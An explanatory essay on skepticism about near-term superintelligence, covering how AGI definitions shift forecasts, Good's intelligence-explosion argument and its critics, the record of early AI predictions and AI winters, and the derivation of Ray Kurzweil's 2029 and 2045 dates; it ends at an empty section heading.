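# Skepticism about near-term superintelligence and the track record of AI predictions

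## What is being predicted, and what do skeptics deny?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Since the 1950s, researchers and futurists have forecast such machines, or machines that equal humans, and many of the predicted dates have passed without either being built. The best-known forecasts whose dates are still ahead come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and, in 2045, the Singularity, when humans merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. Skeptics of near-term superintelligence doubt such forecasts, but their reasons sometimes conflict.

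### The terms, and how they move a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. This definition leaves open, for example, whether the human is an average person or a professional, and how reliable the system has to be. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, using a fairly ordinary definition of AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the poll, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, while 3.9 percent thought it unachievable. The sample is too small to establish the field's average opinion, but researchers who disagree about whether AGI already exists are unlikely to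 agree about when it will arrive.

Surveys of researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and the cost of the machine. Other researchers use the same initials for an easier standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human.

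Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, tried to make that last version measurable. Under his definition, a machine must match the median worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list, with six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that someone interested in jobs would choose different thresholds, perhaps 70 percent of occupations at human cost. He also pointed out that when a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on the list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others.

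A survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how far wording alone can shift a predicted date. The group ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they put the 50 percent date at 2098, 56 years later. Logically, the second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too.

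AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide, but thinks that definitions and question wording account for part of it. One possible cause is that respondents to the group's 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated before they estimated a date for full automation. Thinking about jobs such as surgery may well make full automation look harder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a gap of more than 69 years between the two questions, but mistakenly describes HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition instead of the survey's.

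The term "singularity" is used even more loosely. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, found three uses: rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a process in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one. Kurzweil's Singularity is closest to the first. The third is also called the intelligence explosion, and most arguments for superintelligence arriving soon depend on it.

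### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had an early version of the idea in 1962. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one with that of a baby, then of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The version that others quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps it runs:

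1. People build an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. (Good expected this by 2000.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine can design a still better one, and does.
5. Machine intelligence therefore climbs until it leaves human intelligence far behind.

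Researchers now call the loop in steps 3 and 4 recursive self-improvement. In this loop, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. An intelligence explosion happens if the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence.

Today's skeptics mostly attack step 4. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each generation is 10 percent more capable than its designer. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as capable as the one that started the chain. Now suppose, as Chalmers does in presenting this objection, that the gain halves every time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but the total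 improvement levels off at about 21 percent. Good's argument gives no reason to expect the first series rather than the second.

Chalmers thought this was the most promising objection, though it did not persuade him. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment in a young field, so it does not show that the hundredth improvement comes as easily as the first. He also replied, more convincingly, that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a very large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

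In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts with some respect a parody offered by a teacher in one of his audiences. The parody defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10 percent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how good they can become anyway. Defenders of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion have to explain why designing AI is different. They can reply that software isn't confined to a brain of fixed size, but how much this difference helps their argument is an empirical question.

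Of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, about seven were wholeheartedly skeptical and three mildly so, but none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which disappointed him. Several commentators argued instead that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Later critics have challenged the growth assumptions directly. David Thorstad, for example, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that they are scientifically implausible.

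### Four kinds of skepticism

Some skeptics hold that superintelligence is impossible. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that if brains exploit such processes, an artificial system could exploit them too. John Searle objected that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. His objection does not affect the forecasts, because a machine with superhuman outputs would change the world whether or not it had a mind.

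Others accept that superintelligence is possible but think it is far off. In 2010, Chalmers defended Good's argument but wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

A person can also expect human-level AI soon but think that progress from there to superintelligence will be slow, because of diminishing returns, limits on chips, energy and money, and the time that experiments take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

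The last kind of skepticism is about AI's effects. Electricity took decades to change how people lived, and very capable AI might also take decades while firms, laws and habits catch up. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, to find out how much of the disagreement about AI's economic future is of this kind. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

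Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, instead divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly yield superintelligence, and that the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. Each combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed and scale, not the direction. Those arguments may show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than believers expect.

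By this test, only the claim that superintelligence is impossible disputes the direction. The distinction between direction and scale is not perfectly clean, because if returns diminish as steeply as in the halving series, machines keep improving but never reach superintelligence. A doubt about scale can therefore overturn the whole conclusion. Still, the distinction explains why a skeptic can accept nearly everything AI has done in 2026 and remain a skeptic. The main dispute is over whether superintelligence is far off and whether progress toward it will be slow, and most of what follows concerns those two doubts.

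### How to state and score a forecast

A useful forecast, or timeline, gives a probability for each year rather than a single date. Müller and Bostrom asked highly cited AI scientists for three points on such a curve. In the figures Muehlhauser reproduces, the median answers were a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. The middle figure is the median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median date of 2050 is not a prediction that HLMI will arrive that year, so an arrival in 2035 would not make it false. The question also assumed that science continues without major disruption, so the forecast would not apply in the event of a world war.

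Someone then has to decide whether the event happened, which is called resolving the prediction, and the rule for deciding has to be set in advance. "A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025" is easy to resolve, but "AGI by 2030" is not, as the Cybernews poll suggests.

With outcomes in hand, the usual method is the Brier score. Write the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 for knowing nothing. Here are two invented forecasters and five invented milestones:

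| Milestone | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Penalty | Bold forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 80% | 0.04 |
| B | No | 10% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.49 |
| C | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| D | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| E | No | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.23 |

The scores are nearly equal, and neither is much better than ignorance would earn, but the errors run in opposite directions. The cautious forecaster's probabilities add up to 0.8 expected milestones and the bold forecaster's add up to 3.5, while two milestones happened. These are errors of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10 percent likely will happen.

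The cautious forecaster looks hopeless on milestone A alone, and the bold one does on B alone. Real disputes about AI forecasting often judge forecasters on single results in the same way. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, generalists with a proven record, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of that Olympiad gold-medal score by 2025. AI systems achieved it in July 2025, which gave the forecast a penalty of 0.95 out of a possible 1. The forecast missed badly, but about one in 43 events with a true chance of 2.3 percent does happen, so showing that the forecasters were poorly calibrated would require the rest of their answers.

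Forecasts of superintelligence are mostly too distant to score, so people look for something measurable in the meantime. They most often cite the time horizon, tracked by the research organization METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI may need only minutes. The same AI has a shorter horizon at an 80 percent success rate. On certain software tasks, Williams reports, the 50 percent horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a four-month doubling multiplies it by 8. Neither figure measures how well an AI would do in a job whose tasks are vaguer than those on the test.

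In late 2026 the forecasts are so far apart that planning around them has become difficult. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now says that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones reports, and other prominent people in AI safety have also begun to talk in months or a few years. Governments and companies that believed him would have almost no time to prepare. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed expect even HLMI much later, with the earlier of their two median dates in the 2040s. Their answers are nearly two years old, however, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems.

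## What did the founders of AI predict, and what happened?

AI became a field in the mid-1950s, and by 1970 its founders had made most of the failed predictions that skeptics still cite. According to the common account, every decade or two since then experts have predicted that human-level AI was near, funders have believed them, and disappointment has followed. Checking this account requires reading what the founders wrote, because people often shorten their quotes and a journalist may have invented one of the most famous lines.

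### The predictions and their outcomes

The earliest prediction is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). In it, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) planned the workshop that gave the field its name. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk that Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957, and it contains four predictions for the next ten years. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reprints all four. For later predictions, the table uses the quotations in Muehlhauser (2016), a study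 of past AI forecasts.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the computer | About 2000 | Missed; researchers reported a pass in 2025 |
| Turing, 1950 | People will "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted" | 2000 | Missed, though he set no test for it |
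| McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon, 1955 | "A significant advance" on language, abstraction, human problem-solving or self-improvement | Summer 1956 | Fell short of McCarthy's expectations |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "A digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
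| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Too vague to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 (often cited as 1965) | Machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
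| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed, if a generation is 30 years |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |

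None of these clearly came true on time. Several of them, however, claimed less than their reputation suggests.

Turing forecast only that by around 2000 a computer would fool 30 percent of average interrogators for five minutes. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in a game with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who describes the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. That is only partly a myth, because he did expect a machine to pass the easier version by then. Even the easier version came late. In 2025, according to HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, researchers at UC San Diego claimed that OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 had effectively passed. By 2000, ordinary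 home computers had the storage Turing called for, about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), but nobody had a program that could pass.

The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but gave no date for human-level AI. Its four signatories hoped for progress on one or more of their problems, and they underestimated the effort required, proposing ten men for two months. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that every task on the proposal's list turned out to be much harder than the proposers had claimed. John McCarthy came to agree, saying in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

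Simon and Newell's predictions were much more specific. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess 30 years after their deadline, on vastly more powerful hardware. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes one man's recollection that he read about the chess program behind the prediction "and I laughed, because I knew too much about chess". The prediction about mathematics is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as discovering a theorem and which theorems are important. Colton (2007) was still working through those questions 40 years after the deadline. The music prediction could be counted as true almost at once or disputed indefinitely, depending on how strict the standard is. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon told his audience that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting.

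Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" is probably the most quoted of these predictions, usually without the sentences that followed it. There he applied the principle of comparative advantage, by which a lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon expected people to keep the work in which the machines' lead was smallest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI, and the passage does fit badly with that standard, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. But comparative advantage still applies when machines are better at everything, and Simon did write that they would be technologically capable of any human work within twenty years. He was wrong about that, so his prediction failed by the looser standard of AGI.

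I. J. Good, who made his argument for an intelligence explosion in the same period, kept changing his date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected one in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. The 1965 forecast committed him to little more than even odds, so it is easier to defend than the narrow ranges of 1959 and 1970.

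In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote that machines "may" surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. By 1967 he was less cautious and was "convinced" that a generation would be enough.

### The *Life* quotation

The most extreme prediction in the table is also the least reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect, in three to eight years, a machine of average human intelligence that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later, it would reach genius level. Other researchers supposedly found this a little optimistic and said they would need 15 years.

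Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team had never given him a demonstration because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

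Minsky may nonetheless have said something similar. Muehlhauser did not find a surviving copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later claimed that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but there is no written support for this claim from before 1981. Even so, a disputed quotation from an article with this many errors should not count as a forecast. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists it as a falsified prediction by Minsky, and its entry does not mention the dispute. Leaving the quotation out removes the only forecast in the table that put human-level AI less than a decade away, but the record still includes Minsky's 1967 prediction, which is genuine and also failed.

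### Why success looked close

The founders' optimism rested on programs that worked. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw had built the Logic Theorist, which found proofs of theorems in elementary symbolic logic. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, but finding one means choosing what to try next. The program chose by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help and guarantee nothing. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, applied the same approach more widely:

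1. Compare the present situation with the goal.
2. Find an action that would reduce the difference.
3. If that action isn't possible yet, make it possible, and treat this as a new, smaller goal.

Other groups had results too. One program had learned to tell images of the letters O and A apart, another designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications, and a third played a fairly good game of checkers. Simon warned his audience in 1957 that such examples were still very few, but he still made his ten-year predictions.

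The builders of the Logic Theorist hoped to learn from it how a system could solve difficult problems in general, such as discovering scientific laws from data or understanding English prose (*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, 1957). The distance from logic exercises to English prose looks enormous today, but it looked shorter in the 1950s because, according to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*, people since Aristotle had regarded reasoning as the glory of human intelligence. A machine that could reason seemed to have already mastered the hard part. Many early researchers thought the same of chess, though plenty of brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

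Armstrong and colleagues argue that this confidence was reasonable at the time. The Dartmouth proposers included some of the most qualified people in the world, and they had a long record of breaking complicated problems into simple models and then improving the models. Computers already did arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think parsing a sentence would be harder, though it turned out to be far harder. Researchers later named this pattern Moravec's paradox. High-level reasoning needs relatively little computation, while the perception and movement that people find effortless need a great deal.

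The limits of computer hardware were already a warning sign in 1955. The IBM 701, which one of the proposers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Expecting intelligence from such a machine meant assuming that most of what a human brain does is unnecessary. The proposers wrote that present computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". In 1961, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a human in fairly broad areas, but he still thought it possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.

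### Why small successes did not grow into large ones

Much of the trouble came from what researchers call the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves problems by trying sequences of steps, each additional step multiplies the number of sequences it has to try. Suppose a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁴ sequences, or 810,000. Looking ten moves ahead means examining 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. A computer that examines every sequence has to be 30 times faster to look one move further ahead in the same time. The same program finishes a toy problem with few options and short solutions in seconds, so its speed there doesn't show how slow it will be on longer problems.

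The founders knew in principle that trying every possibility would take too long. In the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a program to analyze chess completely would take only an hour or two to write, but billions of years to produce a result. The reply, which Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper, was that this time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". The Dartmouth proposal also said that trying every possible answer was inefficient. Heuristics were supposed to solve the problem by cutting out unpromising sequences. They did so in small, tidy domains, where the programmer could work out in advance which features of a problem mattered. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell spent much of his later career trying to overcome the inflexibility that kept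 these early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

Faster search would not have been enough to handle language. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would need some primitive notion of the text's meaning, and that this step was "a rather formidable one". A program that handles a few dozen words about a simple scene can do without such knowledge because the programmer has already removed the ambiguities found in general text.

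Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, saw the mood change at MIT. When he visited its AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, he found it growing explosively, and general intelligence seemed near. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and he recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

### Two booms and two winters

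Governments began to lose patience in the 1960s. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which had reviewed machine translation for the US government, found that there was no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect". The government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and funding for that research fell to almost nothing. In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which used it to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities. The US defense research agency, DARPA, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

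Historians often refer to the period that followed as the first AI winter, when funding and interest fell after promises had not been met. They disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, acknowledged the difficulties for basic research but described the decade from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Hillis also remembered explosive growth in 1974, which fits poorly with a winter that began in 1973. The histories that Muehlhauser read differ less about expectations than about funding. By the early to mid-1970s, most AI researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of promising it.

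AI researchers turned to expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as many rules, typically of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this", and apply them to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

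Governments also started funding AI again. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

The second AI winter began in the late 1980s. Expert systems could not learn, they failed on cases their rules did not cover, and their owners had to keep paying specialists to update them. Many of the companies that sold them went out of business. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it was meant to build. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates the start of this winter to 1985 or earlier, which is too early, because the industry was still expanding in 1988.

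AI researchers had warned of the second bust. The term "AI winter" comes from a panel discussion in 1984, near the peak of the boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described a deep unease among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent a winter. Two years earlier, Patrick Winston of MIT had expressed a similar fear to *Fortune*, recalling that researchers short of money had once locked themselves into "ever-increasing exaggeration".

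### What Hubert Dreyfus got right and wrong

The best-known critic of the founders' optimism was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 he wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He was rude about the field, as the report's title suggests, and AI researchers mostly ignored him or misdescribed his arguments.

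Many of those arguments were correct. Dreyfus noticed that early success led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He pointed out that people use context to resolve the many ambiguities in human language, and that the programs of the time had no good way to represent context. He also pointed out that people recognize objects largely by unconscious processes, not by working through a list of features. He concluded that success on a small formal problem was poor evidence about the rest of intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965, and Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, changed his mind after reading the report.

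Dreyfus mistook the limits of 1960s methods for limits of computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could be done directly toward building intelligent machines, and that people would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. The error is clearest in chess. He was right that a strong chess computer was a long way off, and Simon's ten-year forecast was far too optimistic. But in 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, and 30 years later a digital computer beat the world champion. He had also distrusted heuristics, which chess programs used to good effect.

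Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, citing other passages to show that when he wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues are less forgiving, since the 1965 text strongly suggests that progress had a ceiling. On either reading, his argument about methods held up well, unlike his argument about machines.

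It would have been hard to know in 1965 that Dreyfus deserved a hearing, because he had no background in computing and was contradicting the people who did. Another outsider, the librarian Mortimer Taube, had attacked AI in 1961 with arguments that Muehlhauser found unpersuasive, including a misuse of Gödel's theorem. Taube also doubted that intelligent machines were coming, and for decades events seemed to support him, although his reasons were bad.

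Some insiders had doubts as well. At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has an easily described job. That is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI. He thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade another doubter at the discussion, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. When Minsky offered bets on what the IBM 704 would one day be able to read, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

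### Does the story of repeated cycles survive?

Muehlhauser asked whether AI's history of hype justified discounting the forecasts of his own day. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and looked up many of the famous predictions in context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was even then.

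The famous quotations come from a few men, mainly Simon, Minsky and Good. Most early publications on AI don't forecast when human-level machines would arrive, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Some other researchers were optimistic too. McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported by the British researcher Donald Michie, only 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The largest group therefore expected no such computers before 2022, and they were right.

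The 1980s fit the common story less well. Investors and governments did overestimate AI in that decade, but most of them overestimated the commercial value of narrow expert systems. Muehlhauser found the press coverage mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article, for instance, opened by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, then spent most of its length on how hard it was to make even simple programs work. His better evidence is a collection of published forecasts, whose compilers found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power to the level of the human brain, and none had much to do with expert systems.

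That collection is not a fair sample of opinion, since its compilers belonged to a particular circle and may have missed forecasts made elsewhere. But The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has a similar gap, even though it exists to display failures. It lists nothing between the disputed Minsky quotation of 1970 and a prediction by Moravec in 1988.

The story of repeated cycles is therefore only partly right. Funding and commercial enthusiasm rose and fell twice, but prominent AI scientists led only one large wave of overprediction about human-level AI in this period, and it was over by about 1973. The expert-systems boom was closer to a technology bubble than to a wrong forecast of AGI. Both cases do fit Dreyfus's pattern, because people took success on a narrow task as a sign that much wider success was close. Muehlhauser's search was unsystematic, by his own account, and concentrated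 on the earliest years. A more thorough search could still find bold forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s, but it would have to find many to support the usual story.

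## How does Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Unlike AI's founders, who mostly gave dates without showing a calculation, Ray Kurzweil shows his, so readers can check it. He came to forecasting as an inventor who had built the first optical scanner that could read any typeface. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he began studying rates of technological change because he thought bad timing caused many technology businesses to fail.

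Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, the year he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and derived 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Mediafax reports that his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. In March 2026 RIA Novosti reported that he still held to them, though it didn't say when he made the remarks it quoted.

In outline, the argument runs:

1. The computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for a century, and the doubling time has shortened. (He measured this.)
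2. The trend will continue, because new technologies will replace exhausted ones. (He assumes this.)
3. The human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. (He estimates this from a few brain regions.)
4. So $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing in the early 2020s. (This follows from the steps above.)
5. Human-level software will take about a decade longer, which gives 2029. (He assumes this.)
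6. In 2045, the computing produced in a year will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains, and people will merge with it. (The number comes from extending the trend. The merger is an assumption, and so is the idea that more computing means more intelligence.)

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of evolution produces methods that speed up the next, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to develop and the first tools took tens of thousands, while the World Wide Web went from nothing to worldwide use in about ten. He concludes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Nobody can test this claim, because overall progress has no unit and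 the result depends on which inventions one counts.

Kurzweil measured computing by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, and plotted this for 49 well-known machines from across the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he notes that computers took 90 years to reach a million instructions per second for $1,000 and were gaining another million every day when he was writing. The growth began long before the integrated circuit and continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to microchips. By the formula he fitted to the data, computing per dollar grew about 250 trillion times over the century. Choosing different machines might change the slope, but it could hardly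 remove a trend this large.

His explanation for the trend is in *The Singularity Is Near*, in an appendix called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

- V = c₁W (better knowledge makes proportionately better computers)
- dW/dt = c₂V (better computers produce knowledge proportionately faster)

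Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself increases and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The equation for dW/dt has the same weakness as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. It assumes that a calculation done today adds as much knowledge as one done in 1950, although the easy discoveries may already be gone. If the rate of knowledge growth were instead proportional to the square root of V, W would eventually grow only as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. The data from 1900 to 2000 clearly fit an exponential better than a quadratic, but they do not show that Kurzweil's feedback loop caused the exponential growth. Rising demand and investment over the century might have produced the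 same curve, but only for as long as they kept rising.

### When does $1,000 buy a brain?

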